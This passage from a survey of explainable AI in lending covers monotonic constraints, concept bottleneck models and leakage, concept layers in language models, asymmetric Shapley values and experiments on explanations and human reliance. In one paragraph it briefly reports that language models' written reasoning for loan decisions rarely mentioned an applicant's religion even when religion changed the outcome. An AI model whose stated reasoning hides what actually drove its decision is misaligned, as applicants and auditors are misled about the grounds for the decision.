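Nobody seems to have independently replicated the mortgage study, although Islam and Bundy published their code and their list of features from the 33 papers. *Domain Knowledge-Aided Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Islam and Eberle, 2022) presents the method again, but the chapter mostly compiles the group's earlier papers, and its experiments are on network attacks. A useful replication would define default, drop the features that come after the loan begins, and compare the five-Cs feature sets with other sets of the same size on loans not used to choose between them.

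Other researchers have since added expert knowledge without changing the learning algorithm. *Integrating Human Knowledge for Explainable AI* (2025) describes a method in which experts use interactive charts to turn raw data into more meaningful features, with predicting COVID-19 as one of its case studies. The method also uses expert knowledge to create the artificial cases for a local explanation. In lending, this could keep LIME from basing its explanation on borrowers who could not exist, a problem that a shorter list of features does not solve.

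## Building knowledge into a model's form and training

A model with eight features chosen to cover the five Cs of credit may still predict a lower risk for a borrower because she missed another payment. Experts can rule this out by restricting the model's form, or discourage it with a penalty during training. They can also require the model to base its predictions on concepts they have named, or leave the model unchanged and build their knowledge of cause and effect into the explanation.

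### A constraint that removes an absurd prediction

Suppose a bank has records of 1,260 past borrowers and trains a model on one feature, the number of payments each borrower missed in the past year.

| Missed payments | Borrowers | Defaults | Prediction without constraint | Prediction with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 200 | 24 | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 2 | 50 | 10 | 20.0% | 18.3% |
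| 3 | 10 | 1 | 10.0% | 18.3% |

A flexible model reproduces the observed default rate of each group, so a borrower with two missed payments could halve her predicted risk by missing a third payment. This is probably because the group with three missed payments has only ten borrowers. Even if its true default rate were 25%, a group that small would have one default or none about 24% of the time.

A monotonicity constraint allows predictions to move in only one direction as a feature rises. Here the bank requires that risk never fall as missed payments rise. The best fit under this rule merges the two groups that break the order and gives both a predicted risk of (10 + 1) ÷ (50 + 10) = 18.3%.

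For a model with many features, *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022), a paper on credit scoring, defines the requirement as

f(a, rest) ≤ f(a′, rest) whenever a ≤ a′

Here a and a′ are two values of the constrained feature, and "rest" is everything else in the file, which can take any values. The guarantee therefore covers every possible borrower, including kinds that don't appear in the training data. But it holds only between two files that are otherwise identical. A borrower who pays off a credit card and closes the account has less debt but also less available credit, so her predicted risk could still go up.

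### How trees and neural networks keep the order

In a boosted-tree program, the user only has to supply the directions. XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints*, a page of the software's documentation, describes a list with one entry per feature: 1 if the prediction may only rise with the feature, −1 if it may only fall, and 0 for no constraint. The program then enforces the list as it grows each tree:

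1. It rejects any split on a constrained feature that would put the two sides in the wrong order. In the example, it would refuse to separate borrowers with three missed payments from those with two.
2. When it accepts a split, it sets a limit between the two sides and passes the limit down to all later splits. If the sides predict 6% and 18%, a limit of 12% stops any later question on the low side from producing a prediction above 12%, and any on the high side from producing one below it.
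3. It adds up the trees. No single tree breaks the order, so the sum can't break it either.

When a tree predicts several outcomes at once, recent versions of XGBoost give both sides of a split the same value if their values violate the required order. The constraints can also rule out every available split, so the tree stops growing earlier than it would without them.

*Monotonic Neural Additive Models* reviews a method for neural networks, which have no splits to reject. The method adds a penalty for violations during training. The penalty can't track every violation, so a separate check after training looks for a counterexample, meaning two files that differ only in the constrained feature and have predictions in the wrong order. If the check finds one, the developer can raise the penalty and train again. The network has the same guarantee as the trees only once the check proves that no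 counterexample exists.

### What monotonicity costs

Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, trained boosted trees with and without constraints on five public credit datasets. Koklev measured the cost as

price = (AUC without constraints − AUC with constraints) ÷ AUC without constraints

A relative loss of 2% would lower an AUC of 0.800 to 0.784. As a check, Koklev also trained models with every constraint reversed, so that, for example, higher debts could only lower the predicted risk. The table gives the results for XGBoost.

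| Dataset | Training cases | Features constrained | Price, expected direction | Price, reversed direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LendingClub loans | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit (consumer borrowers) | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.3% | about 4% |
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 1.1% | 2.5% |

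On the two largest datasets, the constraints barely reduced performance and the reversed constraints reduced it severely, so the experts' directions were probably right. The German test set has only 300 cases, too few to distinguish either loss from zero.

The Polish constraints harmed the model's predictions more than the AUC suggests. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the predicted risk and what happened, got 12.7% worse, and a measure that focuses on the rare bankrupt firms got 14.8% worse. Koklev suspects that 41 constraints were too many for a dataset of this size. Or some of the 41 directions may have been wrong, since reversing them all less than doubled the loss in performance. The five datasets differ in size, subject and number of constraints, so they aren't enough to show which explanation is right.

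A model can also obey every constraint and still reward bad behaviour. Suppose it adds 0.3 to the log odds of default for each payment 30 to 59 days late, and 0.2 for each payment 60 to 89 days late. Both kinds of lateness raise the risk, but a borrower who is 50 days late would improve her score by waiting ten more days. *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) proposes adding a constraint called pairwise monotonicity, under which a longer delay must count at least as much as a shorter one. On a public credit dataset, the paper found a violation between these two categories in a model without the extra constraint. The methods it compared did not differ significantly in accuracy.

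### Limits on interactions

A borrower who knows the direction of an effect still doesn't know its size, and a monotone model may still contain hundreds of trees that no one can follow. The model becomes readable if the developer also limits which features can combine. The developer lists groups of features, and once a branch of a tree has split on one feature, it can split only on features in the same group. If loan-to-value ratio and credit score form one group, and income and debts another, the effect of the loan-to-value ratio can't depend on income.

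If each group has only one feature, the model is additive. *Monotone Tree-Based GAMI Models by Adapting XGBoost* (2023), which is aimed at banks, allows pairs of features. It trains XGBoost under both kinds of constraint, then sorts the trees by the features they use and adds them up into one curve per feature and one surface per pair. The developer can plot these curves and surfaces, which together make up the whole model.

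The joint effect of two features often contains a part that depends on only one of them, so the program moves that part into that feature's own curve. The paper guarantees that the total prediction is monotone but leaves open whether each separate curve should be monotone too. An analyst might therefore see a dip in the missed-payments curve that another part of the model cancels out.

### Deciding through named concepts

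Constraints work on features that already mean something. An X-ray or six months of bank transactions doesn't come in such features, so a model has to construct its own. A concept bottleneck model constructs ones that people have named in advance. It works in two steps:

concepts = g(input)

prediction = f(concepts)

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned ordinary neural networks into models of this kind by giving one layer exactly as many units as there are concepts. The training data need a label for every concept as well as for the outcome. Developers can train the two steps separately, or train them together to minimise

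prediction error + λ × concept error

A larger λ makes the units stick more closely to the concepts they are named after.

For example, a bank's model might read an applicant's transactions and estimate two concepts, each between 0 and 1:

risk = 0.45 − 0.25 × (stable income) − 0.15 × (spends less than she earns)

The model gives her 0.2 for stable income and 1 for spending, so her risk is 0.45 − 0.05 − 0.15 = 0.25. A bank with a limit of 0.22 refuses her. A loan officer who has seen the contract for her new job can set stable income to 1, which lowers the risk to 0.05. With an ordinary network, the officer could only accept or overrule the decision.

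Koh and colleagues tested this on knee X-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. On the X-rays, the typical error in grading arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3 was 0.418, slightly better than the 0.441 of a network without concepts. On the birds, the model misidentified 19.9% of photographs, compared with 17.5% for a network without concepts. The researchers also tried to recover the bird concepts from an ordinary network after training, and got 9.3% of them wrong, about three times as many as the concept models did. If developers know which concepts matter, training the model on them is therefore better than looking for them later.

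Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the grading error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. A program simulated the corrections by inserting the recorded values, so the result shows what corrections could achieve if the person making them were always right. The effect of corrections also depends on how the developers trained the model. When Koh and colleagues set λ to only 0.01 for the X-rays, correcting the concepts slightly increased the error.

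The second step is as readable as any small model, but the first remains a black box. The applicant can learn that the bank's model rated her income as unstable, but not which transactions led to that rating.

### When a concept carries more than its name says

Even the readable step can mislead, because of a problem called leakage. Suppose the bank counts its estimate of "stable income" as correct if it is above 0.5 for a person who has one. Training could then lead the model to give 0.6 to such people in postcodes with many defaults and 0.9 to those elsewhere. The estimates would be 100% accurate, yet the second step could use the gap between 0.6 and 0.9 to penalise people for their postcode. A loan officer who changed 0.6 to 1 would unknowingly erase the postcode signal.

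*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) showed that this can happen with artificial data whose concepts contained no information about the outcome. A model that used fractional concept values still predicted the outcome with high accuracy. Rounding every concept to yes or no reduced accuracy to about 0.5, the same as guessing.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) warns that rounding predicted concept probabilities to yes or no may not stop a model from passing on extra information. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations, so a model can still pass on information by misreporting a few borderline concepts. Rounding also discards real uncertainty, such as a 60% chance that an income is stable.

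Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't reduce accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classifies people as male or female and hides the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". The paper's test starts with the concepts least related to the outcome. It trains one simple classifier on their true values and another on the model's estimates, and if the estimates predict the outcome much better, they contain something extra. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies the same idea to the whole model:

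leakage = model's accuracy − best accuracy anyone could reach from the true concepts

A negative result counts as zero. If perfect knowledge of the two lending concepts allowed at most 80% accuracy and the model reached 85%, the extra five percentage points came from information other than those concepts.

Some newer designs leak more. Concept embedding models represent each concept with a list of numbers, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) says this may make them less interpretable than the original kind. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated how much more each estimated concept revealed about the outcome than its true value did. This leakage score was 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 0.098 for a concept embedding model, although the paper trained each only once. A third design scored 0.002, but only because it predicted the outcome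 directly from the image instead of from its concepts, so a low score is not evidence that a model uses its concepts.

### Is some leakage worth having?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that developers should stop trying to eliminate leakage, the extra information a model uses beyond its listed concepts. No list of concepts covers everything that matters, so a model that uses only the listed ones will often predict badly. The paper argues that developers should instead keep the extra information separate, so that people can still correct the concepts. To encourage this, the developer adds a penalty for wrong predictions that the model makes even when every concept has its true value.

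Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A model that used only these concepts identified 47.6% of the birds. A second model, which also had 500 unnamed signals and the new penalty, identified 73.3%. It estimated the concepts about as well as the first model and responded better to corrections. On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species in its second step matched those of the first model, compared with 2.0 without the penalty.

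This shows that leakage doesn't necessarily prevent corrections, but it is weaker evidence that the model is as interpretable as before. Five large weights on concepts can matter less than 500 small weights on unnamed signals, and the gain of 26 percentage points must have come from those signals. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either when the list is incomplete. The second point confuses explaining the bird's species with explaining the model's prediction. An incomplete list leaves the species partly unexplained, but if a model uses only 22 concepts, those concepts account for everything its second step does.

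If a lender refuses an applicant because of signals that its model's named concepts don't cover, it can't use those concepts to explain the refusal accurately. The lender would do better to find out which concepts are missing and add those it can.

### Language models with built-in concepts

The same choice arises with language models, because no list of concepts can cover everything people write about. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs built a much larger model, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers.

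Its developers extracted over 33,000 concepts from millions of documents, then trained a program to label over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) with these concepts.

Just before Steerling-8B chooses a word, a concept layer splits its internal state into named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. Each candidate word's score is exactly the sum of their contributions, so a user can see how much each concept added, or turn one up or down and watch the output change. The layer takes up 4% of the parameters. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark scores of similar-sized open models, each trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller experiments, the concept layer reduced performance by a small amount that did not grow with computing power, and larger models relied more on the concepts and less on the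 remainder.

This could help with the hidden biases in language models' loan decisions, where the written reasoning rarely mentioned an applicant's religion even when it changed the outcome. An auditor could suppress the concepts related to religion and see whether the decision changed. But even if the decision stayed the same, religion might still have affected it through the unnamed concepts. The sum also starts late in the calculation, so it doesn't show why the earlier layers found a concept in an applicant's letter.

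Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, call a model's concepts intrinsic only if changing them changes the output. They accept models that also pass information through a channel without named concepts, but they think this trades some faithfulness for better performance. One such model, CB-LLM, uses adversarial training to keep the concepts out of that channel. A second network predicts the concepts from the channel, and training continues until those predictions fail. Otherwise, when someone corrects a concept, the channel could still carry its old value and undo the correction.

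### Penalties for contradicting experts

A developer who is fairly confident about a direction, but not certain, can penalise violations without forbidding them. Repetto (2021), in *Multicriteria interpretability driven Deep Learning*, did this for company bankruptcy with a neural network that minimised

λ₁ × prediction error + λ₂ × size of the weights + λ₃ × k(x) × slope

The slope measures how fast the predicted risk rises with a feature. The function k(x) is 1 at feature values where experts believe risk should fall, −1 where they believe it should rise, and 0 where they have no opinion. λ₁ and λ₃ set the balance between the data and these beliefs, so strong enough evidence can outweigh them.

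Repetto used six financial ratios from 5,910 Polish companies, 410 of which went bankrupt. Without the penalty, the network predicted a higher risk of bankruptcy as profits rose relative to sales. Repetto chose a k(x) that is close to 0 when a ratio is negative and close to 1 when it is positive, so the penalty applied only to profitable firms. With moderate penalties, the effects of the ratios agreed with earlier research on bankruptcy.

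The network's AUC on the test data rose from 0.577 to 0.821. Most of the gain probably came from the experts' beliefs, because penalising only the size of the weights helped much less during validation. With half of the data for training, the AUC was still 0.823, compared with 0.641 for the network without the penalties. However, the starting AUC of 0.577 was barely better than guessing and left plenty of room for improvement. The AUC of a second type of network fell from 0.582 to 0.518.

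In Koklev's experiment, expert knowledge made boosted trees perform worse on data from the same Polish collection. The two studies used different subsets and numbers of features, but the contrast suggests that expert knowledge helps most when a model has learned little from the data alone.

The penalty can also be negative, so where k(x) is 1, a steep fall in risk gets a lower penalty than a gentle one. Experts may know only that profits reduce the risk of bankruptcy, but the formula pushes the network to make that reduction large. Replacing negative values of the penalty with zero would fix this.

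The penalty makes the network's behaviour more predictable, but how the network calculates its output stays hidden. The penalty also doesn't guarantee the expected behaviour for any particular firm. Repetto had to check the directions afterwards with plots of average effects, a post-hoc method that can miss exceptions.

### Causal knowledge in the explanation

Experts can also improve an explanation without changing the model. Suppose a bank's model predicts a risk of 40% for anyone with a missed payment and 10% for everyone else. Job loss is also an input, but it doesn't affect the prediction. One borrower in five has lost a job, and 75% of those people have missed a payment, compared with 12.5% of the rest. The average prediction is 17.5%, so the prediction for a borrower with both problems is 22.5 percentage points above average, and an explanation has to divide that difference between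 the two inputs.

Ordinary Shapley values average over every order in which the two facts could be revealed. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, let the user give some orders more weight than others:

φᵢ = Σ over orders π of w(π) × [v(feature i and those before it) − v(those before it)]

The weights w(π) add up to 1, and v is the same as in observational SHAP. If experts say that job loss causes missed payments, the user can give all the weight to the order in which job loss comes first. Learning of the job loss raises the expected prediction from 17.5% to 32.5%, and then learning of the missed payment raises it to 40%.

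| Explanation | Job loss | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | 0 | 22.5 points |
| Observational SHAP | 7.5 points | 15 points |
| Asymmetric, cause first | 15 points | 7.5 points |
| Asymmetric, cause last | 0 | 22.5 points |

The version with the cause first traces the borrower's high risk to the job loss that started her trouble. Job loss would be a poor reason to give in a refusal letter, though, because the model never used it.

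Frye and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one when the researchers placed sex, age, race and native country before the other features. Sex helped predict marital status, occupation and working hours, and ordinary Shapley values had attributed its influence to those features.

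Putting the cause last gives a test for discrimination. Frye and colleagues made up two sets of university admissions data in which men were admitted more often than women, by 62% to 38% and 64% to 36%. In the first, the gap arose only because men and women applied to different departments. In the second, men also benefited from unrecorded referrals. Once department was known, sex had a value of about zero in the first set and a clearly positive value in the second, even though the admission rates were nearly the same.

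The test depends on someone deciding that choice of department is a fair reason for a gap. A lender could hide discrimination through postcode from the test by treating postcode as a fair reason.

The R and Python software *shapr* (2025) calculates these values and accepts a partial causal order, so the user can group features whose order is unknown. It also offers causal Shapley values, which require the user to specify whether the features in a group share a hidden cause. Frye and colleagues warn that a wrong causal order cancels the method's benefits. The explanation still adds up exactly, so the user can't detect the mistake from the numbers.

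### When the experts are wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that experts can be mistaken, and a model forced to fit their beliefs won't show the evidence against those beliefs. For example, if a bank assumes that older borrowers are always safer, but risk actually falls until middle age and then rises again, a model built on the bank's assumption won't show the rise.

| Age | Borrowers | Defaults | Actual rate | Prediction if risk may only fall with age |
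|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 200 | 24 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 to 64 | 600 | 30 | 5% | 6% |
| 65 and over | 200 | 18 | 9% | 6% |

The bank expects 12 defaults among its oldest borrowers, but 18 occur. A plot of the model's predictions would still look the way the experts expected, because the constraint forces it to. Agreement with expert opinion is some evidence that a model has learned something real, but only if the developer did not build that agreement in.

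Koklev advises leaving features such as age unconstrained unless the data support a single direction. A developer can first train a model without constraints and plot its predictions against each feature. A small dip among ten borrowers is probably noise, but a steady rise among hundreds is worth investigating. The developer can then compare the constrained and unconstrained models on loans not used to train either. Koklev scored both models on 1,000 random resamples of the test loans to check whether any difference was larger than chance would produce.

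A test of all the constraints together can miss a single bad one, because the good ones may make up for it. The developer should therefore also remove the constraints one at a time and compare predicted with actual defaults in each range of the constrained feature, as in the table. For the other methods, a developer can similarly vary the weight of a penalty, compare a concept model with one that has no concepts, or recalculate asymmetric Shapley values under another plausible causal order.

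Even a careful test on past loans can give the wrong answer. Suppose the ten borrowers with three missed payments got their loans only because their parents guaranteed them, which the file doesn't record. Their low default rate is then real, and a constraint that raises their predicted risk will look like a mistake on any test set drawn from the same loans. Yet the constrained model would be safer for new applicants without a guarantor. To find out, the bank would have to record the guarantees, or lend to a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay.

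## Whether explanations improve people's decisions

A faithful explanation is of little use to a bank if it doesn't help loan officers make better decisions. Islam and Bundy assumed that familiar credit concepts would help a banker but didn't test this. Other researchers have run more than a hundred experiments in which people made decisions with a model's advice, often accompanied by an explanation. On average, the explanations made no clear difference to the quality of people's decisions. They helped a great deal in a few settings, but those settings differ from lending in important ways.

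Suppose the bank starts showing its officers an explanation beside each predicted risk. The officers might feel better informed, which a questionnaire can measure. They might learn to predict the model's output for a new application. They might make more correct decisions. Or they might rely on the model more appropriately, following its advice when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

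Buçinca and colleagues, cited in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), found that neither people's own ratings nor their results on simplified test tasks, such as guessing the model's output, predicted how well they did on actual decisions.

People can make more correct decisions while relying on a model less appropriately. Suppose the model is right about 80 of 100 applications, and the officers follow its advice 80% of the time whether it is right or wrong. They get 68 decisions right, 64 by following good advice and 4 by overruling bad advice. If an explanation makes them follow 95% of all advice, they get 76 + 1 = 77 right. Their accuracy rises by nine percentage points, but they catch only one of the model's 20 mistakes instead of four. The bank would get 80 decisions right by using the model alone.

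Researchers therefore look for complementary performance, where people and a model together do better than either would alone. They also disagree about what counts as appropriate reliance. An officer who follows a model with a better record than their own may be acting sensibly even when the model turns out to be wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) separates outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the advice was right, from strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether following it was a sensible policy. The usual definition is outcome-graded. By that standard, experiments have generally failed to confirm that explanations help, according to *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023).

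### The pooled results

The largest summary of the evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. They found 106, which yielded 370 results. To compare results from different tasks, they expressed each one as Hedges' g, which is essentially

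g = (average performance together − average performance in the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

A g of 0.5 means the two averages differ by half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individual results vary.

| People with AI, compared with | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
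| The better of the two, in tasks where people choose between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, where people beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with AI advice than without it, but worse than the AI would have done by itself. Showing them an explanation or the AI's confidence made no statistically significant difference to either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to explanations and confidence, and more to the kind of task and whether the person or the AI is better at it.

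Whether a person and an AI do better together than either does alone might depend on their relative skill. Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments in which Cabrera and colleagues used the same screen, the same kind of participants and an AI with 73% accuracy on several tasks. People who were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews reached 69% with the AI's help, less than the AI alone. People who were 81% accurate at identifying birds reached 90%, more than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own opinion.

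Explanations may affect decisions even though the difference was not statistically significant. Results varied greatly between experiments, and explanations might help with one kind of AI and harm with another. In the preprint *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro and colleagues say they had too few studies to detect such differences. They also found signs that researchers had been more likely to publish results in which people with AI beat people alone, so the figure of +0.64 may be too high. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of people alone and AI alone.

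### Learning from feedback

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers to see whether participants had any chance to learn. In the typical study they did not, because they made about 30 decisions in a single session, without practice, and never found out whether they had been right. Only ten of the papers included groups who were told the correct answer after each case.

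Groups that received feedback did somewhat better, though feedback made no evident difference among people who saw no explanations. People who saw explanations but got no feedback did worse than the person or the model alone, whichever was better (g = −0.31, with an interval from −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was +0.3. A plausible reason is that a loan officer who sees "high debts" beside 50 refusals can only judge whether that reason sounds right, until learning which of those borrowers would have defaulted shows when it deserves weight.

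The positive estimate is based on 24 results, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect may be zero. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, and those that gave it may have differed in other ways. However, the effect stayed in the same direction when Berger and colleagues accounted for each of the other factors in the original analysis. They call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

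Feedback on decisions is hard to provide in lending because a mortgage may take years to default, and a bank seldom learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The bank could train officers on old loans with known outcomes, but those would include only approved applicants.

### Accepting right and wrong advice alike

The early experiments that seemed to favour explanations mostly used a model that was much better than the people it advised. Bansal, Wu and colleagues, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), collected several. In one by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people's estimates of home prices were off by $331,000 on average without help and $232,000 with a model's help, while the model alone was off by $200,000. In an experiment on loan defaults, a model's help closed about 68% of the gap between people's performance and the model's. People in these experiments would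 have scored higher by following the model more closely, whether or not they had good reason to. Fok and Weld cite the home-price experiment as evidence that people decide about equally well with an interpretable model and with post-hoc explanations of a black box.

Bansal and colleagues designed a fairer test by choosing cases on which the model was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. One group saw the model's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted the most influential words in a review or gave a written argument for an answer. Experts wrote some of the explanations.

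In every group, people working with the model did better than either people or the model alone. But the groups that saw explanations did not do significantly better than the group that saw only the model's answer and confidence. The explanations often made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

In a pilot study with beer reviews, some participants saw only the words that supported the model's answer, while others also saw the words against it. A review might open with praise and end in disappointment, and a reader who saw only the praise highlighted could easily stop there. Showing both sides seemed to make people less likely to accept wrong answers, but it also made them less accurate overall. In the main study, showing the second side only when the model was unsure did not significantly improve final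 accuracy either. A bank could likewise list the reasons for and against approving a loan, but these results give no strong grounds to expect better decisions.

### Heatmaps for factory workers and radiologists

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, got much better results with experts doing their own jobs. Workers at a Siemens factory each inspected 200 pictures of electronic products for defects. In a second experiment, 113 US radiologists each examined 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. All participants saw a score from the AI, and a randomly chosen half also saw a heatmap of the areas that most affected the score. The table uses balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on cases with a defect or lesion and accuracy on cases without one.

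| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

In the factory study, workers with heatmaps followed more of the AI's correct predictions and overruled more of its wrong ones than workers without heatmaps, and they took no longer. Nearly three quarters of those with heatmaps did better than the AI alone, which scored 95.6%.

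The radiologists also became more accurate, but they overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes. Those with and without heatmaps both found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain came from correctly clearing more healthy patients. The figures imply that radiologists with heatmaps cleared about 77% of these patients, compared with 68% for those without. Heatmaps seem to have made cautious doctors more willing to accept the AI's verdict, which improved their accuracy because the AI was usually right. This result is closer to the general rise in acceptance that Bansal and colleagues found than to the workers' better judgement.

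Neither experiment included people working without the AI, so the results do not show whether the pairs achieved complementary performance. Unlike many studies, however, both experiments isolate the effect of the heatmap.

### Loan applications

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) tested how explanations affect people's loan decisions. They recruited 288 people online, most with little or no experience of lending, and divided them into six groups. One group had no help. Another saw a random forest's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its overall accuracy of 83%. The other four groups each saw this information plus a different kind of explanation: similar past applications, SHAP values, an anchor rule or counterfactuals. Participants practised on eight applications with feedback, then decided eight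 more without it, for a small bonus per correct answer.

Cau and Spano expected SHAP to produce the most accurate decisions, but it had no significant effect by the strict threshold they had set in advance. Counterfactuals came closer but also missed it. In a later analysis that separated right advice from wrong, the researchers found a significant gain from counterfactuals, and signs that the gain was smaller when the advice was right. This pattern would be useful, since people need help when the advice is wrong, but the analysis was unplanned and needs repeating. Participants also found counterfactuals harder to understand than SHAP values, even though there was better evidence that counterfactuals helped them.

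The model was wrong about three of the eight scored applications. The table averages how often participants agreed with its advice.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence high | 88% | 79% |
| Model's confidence low | 57% | 72% |

Overall, people who received advice agreed with it 69% of the time when it was right and 77% of the time when it was wrong. They decided correctly in only 52% of cases, although they would have scored 62.5% by copying the model. The displayed confidence strongly influenced them and led them to reject a lot of good advice.

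Participants may sometimes have agreed with wrong advice because the application misled them as well as the random forest, rather than because of over-reliance, the habit of accepting advice that one should have rejected. They saw the advice and the application at the same time, so the experiment didn't measure what they would have decided without the advice, a problem that Cau and Spano acknowledge. Cau and Spano also chose a higher proportion of mistakes than the model normally makes. This gave them more chances to observe over-reliance but made the stated accuracy of 83% misleading for these cases.

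### More confident fraud analysts

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) studied people whose work is closer to a loan officer's. Most of the researchers work at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. The 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets, including German credit records and real financial transactions. Each participant saw some cases with no explanation and others with one of eight versions of SHAP, which differed in how they filled in "unknown" features. The screen showed the model's score, a bar chart of SHAP values and the main reasons in words.

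No version reliably improved accuracy, but several made analysts more confident. The observational version had the largest effect on confidence, multiplying the odds of reporting higher confidence by 1.58. If an analyst would otherwise have felt strongly confident in half of cases, this would raise the share to about 61%. The interventional version, which gives no credit to features the model never uses, had no significant effect on confidence.

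Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that explanations create a serious risk of automation bias, a tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The risk is real, since a confident analyst may be less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. But their experiment measured confidence and did not find that explanations led to more wrong decisions. It was also too small to rule out a useful benefit. For the version with the best result on accuracy, the data are compatible with anything from about 20% lower to about 70% higher odds of a correct decision.

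The researchers also checked whether standard computed measures of explanation quality could replace tests with people. These measures included how quickly the model's certainty falls when the top-ranked features are removed, and whether an explanation concentrates on a few features. None was positively associated with how clear analysts found the explanation or how confident they felt. Islam and colleagues' explainability score similarly rewards short explanations, so this result is a reason to be cautious about it.

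### Overruling a biased model

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl tested whether explanations help people catch a model that discriminates. An AI system read short biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Its explanations highlighted either words related to the job, such as "research" and "schools", or words related to gender, such as "he" and "she". According to Gallaga's summary, *When Should Humans Override AI?*, participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the system when it highlighted gender-related words, because they suspected bias. These decisions to overrule it were no more accurate than the others.

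A suspicious feature in an explanation shows that something may be wrong with the model, but not which of its answers are wrong. Suppose a loan model penalises women slightly. An applicant with very high debts may still be a bad risk, and an officer who approves her because "gender" appears in the explanation has made a poor loan without fixing the model. Officers who watch for "gender" may also miss discrimination through postcode, if the explanations list only ordinary financial features. De-Arteaga warns that explanations can create a false sense of trust.

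### What an explanation could add for an ideal reasoner

These experiments leave open how much an explanation could possibly help. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, answer this with decision theory, by measuring information in terms of the decisions it improves:

value of information = expected payoff of the best decisions with it − expected payoff of the best decisions without it

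Model A, the example with two yes/no features, illustrates this. Assume that its predicted risks are exactly right, that a repaid loan earns the bank £2,000 and that a default costs it £7,000. Lending is then profitable on average whenever the risk is below about 22%, so the bank uses that as its limit.

| Applicant has | Share of applicants | Risk | Expected profit from lending |
|---|---|---|---|
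| Neither factor | 25% | 0.10 | £1,100 |
| One factor | 50% | 0.20 | £200 |
| Both factors | 25% | 0.50 | −£2,500 |

An officer who knew nothing about individual applicants would face an average risk of 0.25 and lose an average of £250 per loan, so they should refuse everyone and earn nothing. An officer who knew both features and what they implied about risk would refuse only applicants with both, and earn an average of £375 per applicant. The information is therefore worth £375 per applicant.

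Now the bank adds SHAP values. Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal reasoner gains nothing from them:

1. A fixed procedure computes the explanation from the applicant's features and the model's prediction.
2. Someone who already has the features and the prediction could compute the same explanation, so seeing it cannot change their estimate of the risk.
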